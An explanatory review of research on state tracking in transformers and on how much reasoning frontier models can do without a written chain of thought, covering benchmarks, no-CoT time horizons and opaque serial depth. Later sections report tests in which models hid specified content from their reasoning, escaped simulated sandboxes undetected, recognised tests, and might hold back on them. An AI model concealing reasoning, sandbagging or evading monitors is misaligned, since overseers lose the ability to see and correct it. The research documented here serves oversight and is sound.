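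Models with the same architecture can learn different mechanisms. In some cases, just reordering the training data was enough to change which one a model learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative and parity-associative algorithms. Pythia models usually learned the associative algorithm if they had been pretrained on text and the parity-associative algorithm if they were trained from scratch. Training a model on parity first reliably pushed it towards the parity-associative algorithm. Two models with the same design and training lists can therefore be equally accurate on short lists but fail at different lengths and in different ways.

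### Why accuracy falls suddenly

Li and colleagues found that accuracy stayed near 100% up to a certain list length, usually close to the training length, and then dropped steeply. Models of different depths seem to show a similar drop. A two-layer model tracked eight permutations well, but its accuracy collapsed on lists of 16. A four-layer model tracked 30, but its accuracy collapsed on lists of 64.

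A model that composed permutations one at a time, with a small chance of error at each step, would lose accuracy gradually as lists got longer rather than fail at a particular length. With a 1% risk of error per step, it would get about 90% of lists of 10 right, 61% of lists of 50 and 37% of lists of 100.

Combining blocks produces a cutoff in list length. If the blocks in the last layer cover 64 permutations, the model has all the information it needs for a list of 64, but for a list of 65 it lacks the first permutation. When all permutations are equally likely, missing one makes every answer equally likely, so accuracy falls to chance. Adding a layer moves the cutoff, but accuracy still drops just as sharply there.

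Accuracy should decline more gradually when later updates erase earlier ones. A model that has access to only the last 64 updates can still give the current value of any variable those updates overwrote. As the list grows, the model is wrong only about variables that have not changed for a long time.

Depth therefore predicts the longest list of permutations a model can track, but models often fail on shorter lists because of the lengths they were trained on. Li and colleagues trained some models in stages, starting with the first 10 permutations of each list, then the first 25, 50 and 100. After the second stage, all five models tested were perfect on lists of 25. Those with the associative algorithm could already handle lists of 50. The others had enough layers to do so, but had to train on lists of that length first.

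### From 256 updates to 64,000

The longest tests of small models come from *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, the paper that sorts tasks into four levels. Its benchmark, StateBench, consists of programs that update up to 16 variables. The researchers generated programs that mix swaps with overwriting, then made three easier versions by replacing each swap with an addition that gives the same value, a plain overwrite, or a repetition of the variable's initial value. The four versions have the same numbers of variables and updates, and differ mainly in the kind of tracking they require.

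The paper compares transformers with Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design that updates a stored state at every token, and with hybrids that contain both kinds of layer. All the models had 275 million parameters. They were trained on programs with 8 to 256 updates and tested on programs with up to 64,000.

| Level | Transformers | Gated DeltaNet | Hybrids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write once | learned, but worse on longer programs | right at every length | almost always right |
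| Overwrite by value | learned, but worse on longer programs | right at every length | almost always right |
| Update from its own value | fail on longer programs | right at every length | almost always right |
| Swap by reference | not fully learned even at training lengths | learned, but fails on longer programs | similar to Gated DeltaNet |

On the two easiest levels, how well the transformers handled longer programs depended on how they encoded position. Those without a position code got worse as soon as programs exceeded the training length. Those with rotary codes, which most current language models use, did not get worse until about ten times the training length, or roughly 2,500 updates.

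One pass can in theory track write-once updates at every length, even with a fixed number of bits, so the distinction between TC0 and NC1 does not explain the failure on them. Researchers had expected trained transformers to generalise to longer inputs on tasks of this kind. The failure is evidence against that expectation, at least for models of this size.

The theorem doesn't explain the transformers' trouble with swaps at the training lengths either. Composing 256 swaps in pairs takes only eight rounds, and some of the programs have just two or four variables, whose permutations form soluble groups. The 12-layer Pythia models of Li and colleagues learned to compose 100 permutations of five objects, but they were trained with a target at every position, whereas the StateBench models had targets only for the final values at the end of each program. Answer-only training worked badly for He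 and colleagues, so this difference probably accounts for much of the gap.

The recurrent models had the same sparse targets and still learned the swaps, so architecture affects what a model learns as well as what it can express. But for recurrent models too, being able to express a general solution did not guarantee learning it. One version of Gated DeltaNet can reverse the sign of what it has stored and can in theory track swaps at every length, but after training it remained accurate only up to about ten times the training length. The version without sign reversal failed as soon as programs exceeded the training length.

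The paper also examined which swap programs were hardest. For each program, it measured the share of steps at which changing a variable's value could change the final result, a measure close to the sensitivity discussed earlier. The median share was 0.08 for the two easier levels and about 0.75 for the two harder ones. Even models that had learned to track swaps were less accurate on programs with higher sensitivity. Showing the models the less sensitive programs first slightly helped the transformers with rotary codes at the training lengths and made almost no difference to the others.

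## Released models tested on state tracking

The small transformers in the training experiments were trained almost entirely on lists of updates. Released models are trained on a wide range of text and code, so testing them shows whether ordinary training teaches state tracking.

In some of the first tests, in 2023, Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster described the contents of several boxes in plain English, then moved, added and removed objects, and had language models say what a box contained at the end. Of the models they tested, only OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models, which had been trained on a lot of code, could do this. *Scaling Laws for State Dynamics in Large Language Models* (Li, Raman and colleagues, 2025) found that the much older GPT-2 XL predicted the next state correctly about 70% of the time in simple settings, but less than 30% of the time with more than five boxes. In *Exploring State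 Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025), GPT-4 and Llama 3 could track state in all three tasks. But a single score on such a task does not show which kinds of update a model can follow, and emptying and refilling a box is much easier to track than swapping the contents of two boxes.

### One problem in six wordings

StateBench, the benchmark in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, tests each of the four levels of state tracking separately. For the tests of existing models, the researchers also wrote out every program in six ways:

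- assignments in code, such as `a <- 8`
- instructions for filling in spreadsheet cells
- cubes that someone paints the same colour as other cubes
- people who move to the room where someone else is
- status lights that copy each other's colour
- "magic numbers" scattered through an unrelated essay, as in the long-context benchmark RULER

A swap takes three steps in every format. For Alice and Carol to swap rooms, Taylor goes to Alice's room, Alice goes to Carol's, and Carol goes to the room where Taylor is now. The programs contain 11 to 64,000 updates, with a median of 49, and the longest prompts have almost a million tokens. At the hardest level, at most 64 updates per program overwrite a variable with a new value, so nearly all the updates in a long program belong to swaps.

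The researchers tested Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and a hybrid version that also contains recurrent Gated DeltaNet layers. Both were trained on the same text. The models chose among five possible final states instead of writing an answer, so guessing would score 20%. Their best scores across the six formats were high on write-once programs, about 90% on overwriting, and no better than guessing on swaps, even in the shortest programs.

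The hybrid's failure suggests that the architecture is not the main problem. Its recurrent layers can in theory track swaps at any length, and hybrids about 25 times smaller learned swaps when trained directly on StateBench. Ordinary pretraining apparently did not teach the larger hybrid to track them. Since the standard Olmo 3 had the same training data, its failure on swaps is only weak evidence for a limit on transformers.

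Accuracy depended heavily on the wording. Small pretrained models got nearly all write-once programs right in the magic-number format, but were close to guessing when the same programs described a spreadsheet. The 7-billion-parameter models also did better on long programs in the magic-number format. The updates are the same in both formats, so a depth limit cannot explain these differences. Results from a single wording may therefore reflect that wording more than the models' ability to track state.

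### Frontier models with room to write

The researchers also tested four recent commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. These had to write the final state themselves, which makes a lucky guess much less likely. All four did well on write-once programs and overwriting. On counters and swaps, their accuracy fell to chance once prompts reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. A median program has roughly 25 tokens per update, so those lengths correspond to a few hundred to a few thousand updates.

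Gemini may have been its developer's strongest model, but the other three were not. Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, describes Sol and Luna as less powerful than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* has since announced an upgrade to Sol. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.2 at twice the price of Opus 5.5.

Prompt length alone does not explain the failures, because the easier versions of the programs are about as long. In those versions, the model only has to find the last line that sets each variable. In a program with swaps, that line may refer to another variable, whose value depends on an earlier line, and so on. The longest such chain in StateBench has about 32,000 links.

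It matters whether the models could write out their reasoning, because the theorems about a single pass don't apply to a model that writes a step for every update. The StateBench paper calls them reasoning models but does not report how much reasoning it allowed, how long the output could be, or whether the models had tools. The companies' documentation answers part of the question:

- Google's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* lists three levels of thinking, low, medium and high, and says that a request for "minimal" returns an error. Medium is the default, according to Google's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash*.
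- Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5*, which compares the company's current models, lists thinking as "always on" for Claude Opus 5.5. But this thinking is adaptive, which Anthropic explains as leaving the model to determine whether to think about a request and how much.
- OpenAI lets developers turn reasoning off for GPT-6 Sol and Luna, so these two may have answered immediately.

Gemini therefore almost certainly wrote some reasoning, and Claude could have. Neither had room to write down every change in the longest programs, which have 64,000 updates. Claude Opus 5.5 can produce at most 128,000 tokens, or two per update, and Gemini 3.8 Flash can produce 65,536, or about one per update. But the failures began with much shorter programs. If noting a new value takes ten tokens, 4,000 updates need 40,000 tokens, which is within both limits. Unless the researchers set a lower limit, these two models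 must have written too little or made mistakes.

If any error spoiled the final state, even a model that handled 99.9% of updates correctly would get only 2% of programs with 4,000 updates right.

The frontier results are therefore evidence of a limited budget or limited reliability, and do not confirm the one-pass theorems. Even if all four models had answered immediately, the difference between TC0 and NC1 would not explain why they failed on counters, which TC0 circuits can track. The models probably had no tools, though Gemini 3.8 Flash can run code if a developer enables it, and a short Python script would solve any StateBench program.

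### Sixty orientations in words

He et al. controlled how much a model could write. They expressed the word problem for $A_5$ in ordinary language by naming its 60 permutations after orientations of an object, such as "Upright-North". The prompt gives the starting orientation, a list of rotations, and a table for each rotation that shows the result for every orientation. The model has to name the final orientation, which it can find by looking up one table entry per rotation.

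He and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on 200 lists of each length, from 4 to 16 rotations. The models could write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning before answering. In a second condition, the researchers replaced the finished reasoning with the same number of filler tokens. They ran the same tests on two soluble groups, on parity (tracking a coin that someone flips or leaves alone), and on counting marked items in a text. The table shows the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy with its own reasoning and with filler.

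| Task | Length 4 | Length 6 | Length 8 | Length 16 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A_5$ | 62% / 1% | 37% / 2% | 29% / 1% | 4% / 2% | 1.7% |
| $A_4 \times \mathbb{Z}_5$ | 65% / 3% | 45% / 3% | 24% / 1% | 4% / 3% | 1.7% |
| Counter that wraps round at 60 | 60% / 1% | 32% / 2% | 14% / 1% | 1% / 1% | 1.7% |
| Parity | 64% / 56% | 73% / 51% | 72% / 44% | 91% / 48% | 50% |
| Counting marked items | 99% / 97% | 99% / 65% | 97% / 38% | 97% / 17% | |

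Without their reasoning, no model scored more than 3% on $A_5$ at any length. The Necessity theorem predicts this for long lists, but it cannot explain a failure on four rotations. The four-layer transformers that He and colleagues trained from scratch followed about 30 permutations in one pass. The Qwen3 models are far larger, but their task was harder in one respect, because they had to read the tables from the prompt instead of learning them during training.

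The other tasks also show that depth is not the explanation. Accuracy fell just as far on the two soluble groups, whose ceiling is 1. Before the experiment, He and colleagues expected filler to make almost no difference on those groups or in the counting task, and they report that they were wrong. With their reasoning intact, the models did about equally well on all three groups. He and colleagues conclude that the models work through the rotations one by one and do not use the shortcuts that soluble groups allow.

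The low scores with reasoning are more surprising, since four table lookups should be easy for a model that can write out its steps. If every step had the same risk of error, 62% on four rotations would imply 38% on eight and 24% on twelve. The model scored 29% and 7.5%, so something else must have lowered its scores on longer lists. The 2,048-token limit is a likely cause. He et al. interpret the decline as an example of the Depth theorem, under which a chain of fixed length is not enough for ever longer inputs. But twelve orientations take well under 2,048 tokens to write, so the models probably spent most of their tokens on something other than the running result.

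The parity scores also raise doubts about the set-up. Even with its full reasoning, Qwen3-8B was right only 47% of the time about the state of a coin after four flips or non-flips. A model that had kept any record of the flips should do far better. He and colleagues closed the reasoning block and forced an immediate answer in a fixed format, which may have prevented some models from using what they had written. Longer reasoning limits and several answer formats would better show what current models can do with a chain of thought.

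### Erasing and shuffling mathematical reasoning

Next, He and colleagues edited the reasoning that models wrote while solving mathematics problems. They tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and Qwen3-32B, on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. They also tested Qwen3-32B on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a harder American competition. The models wrote up to 8,192 or 16,384 tokens of reasoning, depending on their size. The researchers then changed this text and made the models answer without any more reasoning.

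Replacing the reasoning with filler lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 52 to 60 percentage points. For Qwen3-32B, it lowered accuracy by 82 points on AIME 2024 and by 69 points on AIME 2025. Random tokens, copies of the question and an empty reasoning block had similar effects.

Nobody knows the highest accuracy that one pass could reach on these benchmarks. He and colleagues interpret the remaining accuracy, between 13% and 33% on MATH-500, as the share of problems that the models can solve without serial computation. It is safer to treat this share as a lower bound, because the soluble groups and the counting task show that a model can lose nearly all its accuracy under filler on a task that one pass could in principle solve.

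Cutting the reasoning short gives a better idea of when the answer becomes available. The table shows the results for Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024.

| Share of the reasoning kept | Correct answers | Right answer already appears in the kept part |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13% | 16% |
| 50% | 33% | 38% |
| 75% | 60% | 68% |

When its reasoning was cut off partway, the model answered correctly about as often as the reasoning had already stated the right answer, so it seems the model could rarely finish a solution in the final pass. This is evidence against the idea that the model had computed the answer from the start and did not use the reasoning to get it. The evidence is not conclusive, because a model may have information that it fails to express after its reasoning is cut off.

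Shuffling the sentences of the completed reasoning changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points on every model and benchmark. One of those sentences usually states the answer, and the last pass only has to find it, so the order may still have mattered while the model was writing.

Shuffling individual tokens hurt accuracy as much as deleting the whole text. Qwen3-32B scored 0% on AIME and 33% on MATH-500, although the correct answer still appeared in 33% to 45% of the shuffled texts. He et al. suggest that recovering the answer would require serial computation. A simpler explanation is that nothing in the shuffled text marks which number is the answer. Their two models with identical chains illustrate that a drop after shuffling is not evidence about the reasoning itself.

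He and colleagues trained more Qwen3 models with reinforcement learning, using either rewards for correct answers or random rewards, and nearly all of the models still depended on their reasoning. The researchers excluded three of the 22 versions from the comparison because their forced answers were the same whatever happened to the reasoning.

### Direct answers on standard benchmarks

Asking for a direct answer from the start is a fairer test of what a model can do without reasoning. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, did this with Qwen 2.5 models of 7 and 32 billion parameters and with Llama 3.1 8B. All three are older models without a hidden reasoning phase. With chain of thought, they could write up to 2,048 tokens. For direct answers, the limit was 32 tokens on most benchmarks, 64 on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 256 on HumanEval,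 where the task is to write a Python function.

Chain of thought raised accuracy by 54 to 68 percentage points on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On MMLU and ARC-Challenge, which mainly test knowledge, it raised accuracy by only 0 to 4.6 points. Kurtulush had predicted that extra steps might lower accuracy on such questions, but found no significant drop. The models may have seen many of these questions in training, and their direct answers on ARC were already 82% to 95% correct, which left little room for improvement.

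The most useful comparison is between easier and harder problems within a benchmark. The table shows Qwen 2.5 32B's accuracy on GSM8K by number of calculation steps.

| Steps in the problem | Problems | Direct answer | With chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 54% | 98% |
| 2–3 | 444 | 54% | 95% |
| 4–6 | 294 | 18% | 92% |
| 7 or more | 14 | 7% | 93% |

Direct answers became much less accurate between three and four steps, while accuracy with chain of thought hardly changed. Direct answers also became less accurate on MATH, but more gradually. Chain of thought raised accuracy by 60 to 65 points on versions of the GSM8K problems with new names and numbers, as much as on the originals, so memorised answers do not explain the benefit.

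This fits the idea that a model needs written steps when each calculation depends on the last. However, the direct condition allowed more than one forward pass, and 32 tokens are enough to write a short calculation. The models also did more computation when they wrote more, and Kurtulush acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate the effect of this extra computation from that of writing down intermediate results. A condition with filler of the same length would help separate the two.

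The link to complexity theory is much weaker. Kurtulush classifies GSM8K and MATH as P-complete, which would put them among the hardest problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. But complexity classes describe how the required work grows with the input, and GSM8K problems take only two to eight steps by design. Kurtulush also based the study's predictions on Chen, Peng and Wu's theorem about chains of lookups, but calculated that the theorem guarantees failure for the 7-billion-parameter model only once prompts reach about $10^{10^{34}}$ tokens, so it can't support predictions about these benchmarks.

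The HumanEval results do not fit a simple account of depth either. Chain of thought raised the larger Qwen model's score by 23 points and lowered the smaller one's by 29, from 74% to 46%, and Kurtulush does not explain the drop. The breakdown by difficulty seems to contain an error, because the larger model's direct scores average about 16% across the groups, while its overall direct score is 62%.

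### Hard state tracking in real code

StateBench examines whether the harder kinds of tracking occur in ordinary programs, using CruxEval, a benchmark of short Python functions with example inputs and outputs. For each function, it follows the path the program takes on the given input, writes out any loops step by step, and measures sensitivity as it does for its own programs, by the share of steps where a change could affect the output.

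Most of the functions had either very low or very high sensitivity. StateBench programs with counters or swaps also tend to have high sensitivity, so the paper concludes that understanding much real code requires the harder kinds of tracking.

This conclusion goes further than the evidence. In StateBench, individual write-once programs have sensitivities from 0 to 0.91, and those with swaps from 0.04 to 1, so we cannot infer a program's level from its sensitivity. The theorem connecting the two concerns how sensitivity grows as inputs get longer, and a single short function has no growth rate. Counters and swaps also have almost the same median sensitivity. We therefore cannot tell from the comparison how often code goes beyond what TC0 circuits can track. For example, a function that sums a list of prices is highly sensitive because every price affects the total, but attention can compute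 the sum in one layer. CruxEval is also an imperfect sample of real code because a language model wrote its functions.

Composing permutations is still relevant beyond puzzles, because other tasks that Li and colleagues list, such as evaluating Boolean expressions, reduce to it. This shows that hard cases exist, but not that they are common. An expression in ordinary code rarely has more than a few levels of nesting. Many programs that perform thousands of swaps are also easy to predict without following each swap. For example, a reader can work out the final list of a sorting program by putting the input in order.

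*Learning State-Tracking from Code* turned permutations into records of interactive programming sessions in which some lines print a variable's current value. Recurrent networks that can track state learned the task in this code form, but the paper reports that transformers still failed.

Short chains of dependent updates may matter more in practice than long ones. The payroll example took only three renamings, and the Qwen3 models could not combine four rotations without writing. Most everyday updates simply overwrite an old value, and current models handle these well over long inputs. The StateBench paper acknowledges that we don't yet know how often the harder kinds occur in natural text and code.

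## Measurements of how much frontier models solve without writing

Kurtulush measured how much accuracy three older models lose when they have to answer directly. With newer models, researchers often convert accuracy into the time a human would need for the problems, which lets them compare results across benchmarks and years. They can then state a model's no-CoT ability, meaning what it can solve without writing intermediate steps, in minutes. Estimates for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra mostly fall between ten minutes and an hour, compared with a few minutes for earlier models.

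### From accuracy to minutes

Testers collect problems, estimate how long each would take a skilled person, tell the model to give only the answer, and grade that answer. The model's 50% time horizon is the estimated time for a skilled person on problems that the model gets right half the time.

One large set of results comes from Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The AI safety organisation tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, knowledge, tool use and questions relevant to safety. On many of these benchmarks the answer is a single token, so the model has one forward pass to find it. The horizon comes from fitting a curve to the results:

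$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^a}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the model's success rate, adjusted for guessing, on problems that take a person time $t$. The horizon is $h$, and $a$ determines how quickly success falls as problems get longer. If $h$ is three minutes and $a$ is 1, the model solves 75% of one-minute problems and 25% of nine-minute problems.

Redwood Research estimated GPT-5.5's horizon at about three minutes, though this is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 50 seconds to about an hour. It also found that the best models' horizon had doubled roughly every year since 2019. At that rate, the best model of 2019 would have had a horizon of a second or two.

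### What can distort the result

A model that has memorised an answer can give it immediately, however long the problem would take a student. Memorisation is especially likely with competition problems, because their solutions are widely available online. New problems reduce the risk, but a model may still remember a trick that a student would have to discover.

The model may also reason where the tester doesn't see it, as Gemini 3.7 Flash did in the image-counting test. Some companies do not let users switch reasoning off, so testers have to check how many hidden tokens the model used. Long answers, such as programs, cause a similar problem because the model can work things out as it writes.

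Parallel shortcuts are harder to rule out, because they involve real computation. One problem that allows such a shortcut is to find the smallest positive whole number whose square ends in 444. A student might notice that the number must end in 2 or 8 and then square 2, 8, 12, 18 and so on, reaching 38 on the eighth attempt. A model could square all the candidates at once in different parts of its vectors and pick the one that works, without doing eight steps in sequence.

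The human times are uncertain because a strong competition student may need ten minutes for a problem that takes most people an hour. Results that use times from different groups therefore cannot be compared directly.

Other distortions make models look weaker than they are. The prompt may not bring out their full ability, or a model that recognises a test may hold back. Redwood Research suggests that AI companies should track the horizon as a lower bound on how much reasoning a model could do without revealing it. That is reasonable when the main risk is a poor prompt, but memorised answers can raise the estimate above what the model can work out.

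### The AI Security Institute's tests

Since May 2026, UK AISI has used its pre-release tests of frontier models to track the properties that make AI agents monitorable. In the institute's December report, Taylor and colleagues conclude that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved, without written work, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best result among the models AISI had tested before was about six minutes. Both figures are estimates of the problems' difficulty. The article does not give the number of problems, the success rate required or a margin of error, so neither figure should be read as precise.

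The ratio between the horizons of GPT-5.5 and Astra may be more reliable than either horizon alone. If AISI overestimated all the human times by the same factor, the error would cancel out, and the horizon would still have grown almost sevenfold. At one doubling a year, that growth would have taken about 2.7 years, but both models came out in 2026.

AISI also told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but struggled to sustain it over tens of thousands of words. The test measures what models can do when instructed, not how often they do it in ordinary use. In simulated sandboxes, recent models also escaped undetected more often than earlier ones when the monitor saw only their actions.

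凤凰网 reports that in 96% of the runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was being tested. This makes a low score weaker evidence of low ability, though it doesn't show that the model performed worse on purpose.

AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misconduct that is hard to hide or that requires long reasoning. How well monitoring catches the second kind depends on how much reasoning a model can do without writing.

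### GPT-6 Astra on a wider range of tasks

Researchers have also run Astra on 37 of Redwood's benchmarks, 31 of which require only a single-token answer. Astra got at least 98% right on ten of the 37, so the suite no longer has enough problems that are too hard for Astra.

The horizon is almost meaningless here because predicted success falls so slowly as problems get longer. The curve fitted to the single-token benchmarks predicts 80% success on one-minute problems, 50% on problems that take two and a half hours, and about 40% on ten-hour problems. The 95% interval for the horizon starts at 13 minutes and extends far beyond the longest tasks in the suite.

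To get a more useful number, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with problems of 2 to 96 hours and assumed Astra would fail all of them. The horizon fell to 19 minutes (interval 8 minutes to an hour). The result depends heavily on this assumption, and nobody has shown that Astra would fail every two-hour problem. With one imaginary benchmark instead of ten, the typical estimate is still more than an hour. Leaving out the benchmarks that Astra has nearly solved gives about 9 minutes, which is probably too low because it excludes Astra's best results.

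The separate benchmarks are more informative. The table compares direct answers from the two models and gives Astra's horizon where the researchers could estimate it.

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Astra's horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% | 24 min (17–41 min) |
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract grid puzzles | 1% | 55% | 6 min (3–96 min) |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% | 1.5 min (1.3–1.7 min) |
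| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% | 1.2 min (0.8–2.1 min) |
| KenKen, number puzzles | 3% | 15% | 15 s (7–25 s) |
| Chains of up to ten lookups | 63% | 100% | too easy to estimate |

The mathematics result broadly supports AISI's. Its interval reaches 41 minutes, and the difference between 24 and 40 minutes could easily come from differences in the problems or in the estimates of human time.

Mathematics is one of Astra's best subjects, however. Its horizon there is about a hundred times as long as on KenKen, where the player fills a grid with numbers that satisfy several arithmetic conditions at once. No single number of minutes therefore describes what Astra can do without writing. In KenKen and sudoku, one entry often determines the next, so these puzzles may need longer chains of dependent steps than mathematics problems that take a person much more time. The grid format may also cause some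 of the difficulty.

Astra also did better with filler. Appending the numbers from 1 to 500 to each mathematics problem raised its accuracy by 12 percentage points, to about 90%. Doubling the amount of filler brought no further gain. Filler adds no sequential steps, so Astra's existing depth was enough to solve at least some of the problems it missed without filler.

### Pretraining and no-CoT ability

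OpenAI studied why models differ in no-CoT ability and in controllability, which is how well a model can control what its chain of thought contains. OpenAI uses both properties as proxies for monitorability. It examined the effects of pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models.

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. Researchers measure how well it does this by its loss:

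$$\ell = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

This is the average, over N tokens, of how unlikely each token $x_t$ was under the model, given the tokens before it. The perplexity is $e^{\ell}$. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argues that developers should use perplexity to compare their progress and inform shared safety standards.

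OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining are better at reasoning without a chain of thought. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) compiles evidence that also shows a strong correlation between the two, which persists after further training.

One likely reason is that pretraining rewards no-CoT ability directly. The model gets one pass to predict each token, and people often write a result without the steps that led to it. If an email lists four invoices and continues "so the total comes to", the next token is part of a number the writer worked out elsewhere. A model that can add the invoices in one pass will predict that number better.

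Models with lower perplexity may also give better direct answers for other reasons. They are often larger, and a larger model may have more layers and so more sequential steps. A model trained on more text may remember more. We can't tell from the correlation how much each factor contributes.

OpenAI also found that some architectural changes improve models' ability to solve problems without a written chain of thought. This could matter for Astra, which is reportedly a looped transformer, meaning it runs the same layers repeatedly. If developers agreed to limit perplexity, they could still get models to do more reasoning without writing by changing the architecture.

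Reinforcement learning and model-generated data affect the second proxy because both can make a model better at controlling its chain of thought. But in March, OpenAI found that controllability fell as models received more post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, so the effect probably depends on what the training rewards.

OpenAI calls the measures of no-CoT ability and controllability imperfect proxies, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought. The two properties can also reinforce each other, because a model with both can leave some of its reasoning out of the text and choose what to write in its place.

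### Human minutes and sequential steps

None of these results contradicts the theorems about a single pass, which concern ever longer inputs. Most competition problems are only a few sentences long, and at that length a fixed number of layers can allow a great deal of computation. Take a standard transformer with 100 layers, vectors of 16,384 numbers and a prompt of 1,024 tokens. By the estimate of Sheffield and colleagues, its depth is

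$$100 \times (4 \times 14 + 10 + 17) = 8{,}300$$

two-input gates. If each line of a 30-line solution needed 200 gates in sequence, the whole solution would need 6,000 and would fit into one pass, though training might not find weights that carry it out.

Human time is also a poor measure of depth. Suppose a solution consists of W small steps, and the longest chain in which each step needs the result of the one before has D steps. A person does nearly all the steps one at a time. If each takes about τ minutes, then

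$$t \approx \tau W, \qquad 1 \le D \le W$$

The time t therefore reflects the total amount of work, whereas the number of layers limits D.

The time a person needs for a task can be very different from the depth D it requires. A dealer who swaps two cups every second makes 360 swaps in six minutes, and each swap acts on the arrangement left by the last. A mathematics problem might require a student to check 40 independent cases for one minute each. A model could check all 40 in parallel and then combine the results, so D would be little more than the number of steps in a single case. The mathematics problem takes a person almost seven times as long as the cup swaps but could require far less depth.

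A rise from 6 to 40 minutes shows that models can now directly answer problems that take people much longer to solve. Better recall, better use of parallel computation and greater depth could all have contributed. The rise therefore does not measure growth in the number of sequential steps a model can do, which may have been more than sevenfold, less, or zero.

The lookup chains are more direct evidence about sequential computation, because each lookup depends on the answer to the one before. Astra followed chains of up to ten lookups without an error in 1,000 questions, while GPT-5.5 was right 63% of the time. Even this test doesn't show exactly how many sequential steps Astra can perform. Ten lookups was the maximum tested, so Astra may be able to follow longer chains. It may also join neighbouring links in parallel, as in the pairing method for permutations, so ten lookups could take as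 few as four rounds.

The total amount of unwritten work matters to overseers of AI agents even if its depth is unknown. A model may now solve a math problem that would take a strong student half an hour and write none of its reasoning in the chain of thought. An overseer therefore cannot assume that a model had to write out its reasoning just because the problem would take a person a long time.

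## Architectures that compute more between written tokens

In a standard transformer, a result can get back to the first layer only through a written token. Developers have already released models that work differently. Some new designs can track five cups through lists of any length in one pass. Others let a model reason at length without writing anything people can read, and researchers have tried to measure how much of this reasoning a design allows.

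### Opaque serial depth

In March 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a measure called opaque serial depth, the longest run of sequential computation a system can do between points where it emits readable text. The measure doesn't count layers, which would be simpler, because people disagree about what a layer is. A normalisation step could be a separate layer or part of another, and an attention layer takes more sequential steps than a single matrix multiplication.

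They therefore use circuit depth, with wires that carry numbers instead of bits. A gate may combine two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or apply a function such as an exponential to one number. The depth of a network that computes the function $f$ is

$$\text{Depth}(f) = \min_{C}\;\max_{P}\;\text{length}(P)$$

where $C$ ranges over the circuits that compute $f$, and $P$ over the paths from an input of $C$ to an output. The circuit's size may grow only polynomially with the network's number of parameters. To get the opaque serial depth of a whole system, one marks the points that people can read and takes the greatest depth between them. If a language model's tokens are all readable, its opaque serial depth is that of one forward pass, however long its chain of thought.

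Finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is probably infeasible, so in practice one finds some circuit and measures its longest path, which gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit ends with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

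- The first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies the ReLU, which takes 2 gates in sequence.
- The second multiplies four numbers by weights (1 gate), adds them in pairs (2 gates) and applies the ReLU (1 gate), which makes 4.
- The output multiplies four numbers by weights and adds them in pairs, which makes 3.

The longest path therefore has 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 gates. The same method gives these bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models, where $T$ is the number of tokens.

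| Model | Depth for $T$ tokens | Depth at the maximum length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ $T$ | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ $T$ | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ $T$ | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ $T$ | 11,662 |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also released a program that computes a bound from a network's code in seconds. Its bounds for Gemma 3 are about 28% higher than those calculated by hand, because it misses some simplifications. The program computed a bound of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token uses only a few of many parallel feed-forward networks, and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which uses about as many parameters per token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that mixture-of-experts designs are probably shallower, but much of the difference is because their example has only 28 layers and Gemma 3 12B has 48.

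### What counts as readable

The result depends heavily on which points count as readable. In November 2026, Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research published a version of the measure with stricter rules for this. Under their rules, a point in the computation is a readable bottleneck only if it meets three conditions:

1. During pretraining, the model learned to produce material there that people can understand, such as text, code or images.
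2. The developer has not added other kinds of output, such as hidden vectors or invented tokens.
3. The developer has not changed the model so that it treats the output as a code for something else. Turning hidden vectors into text and back again would break this rule.

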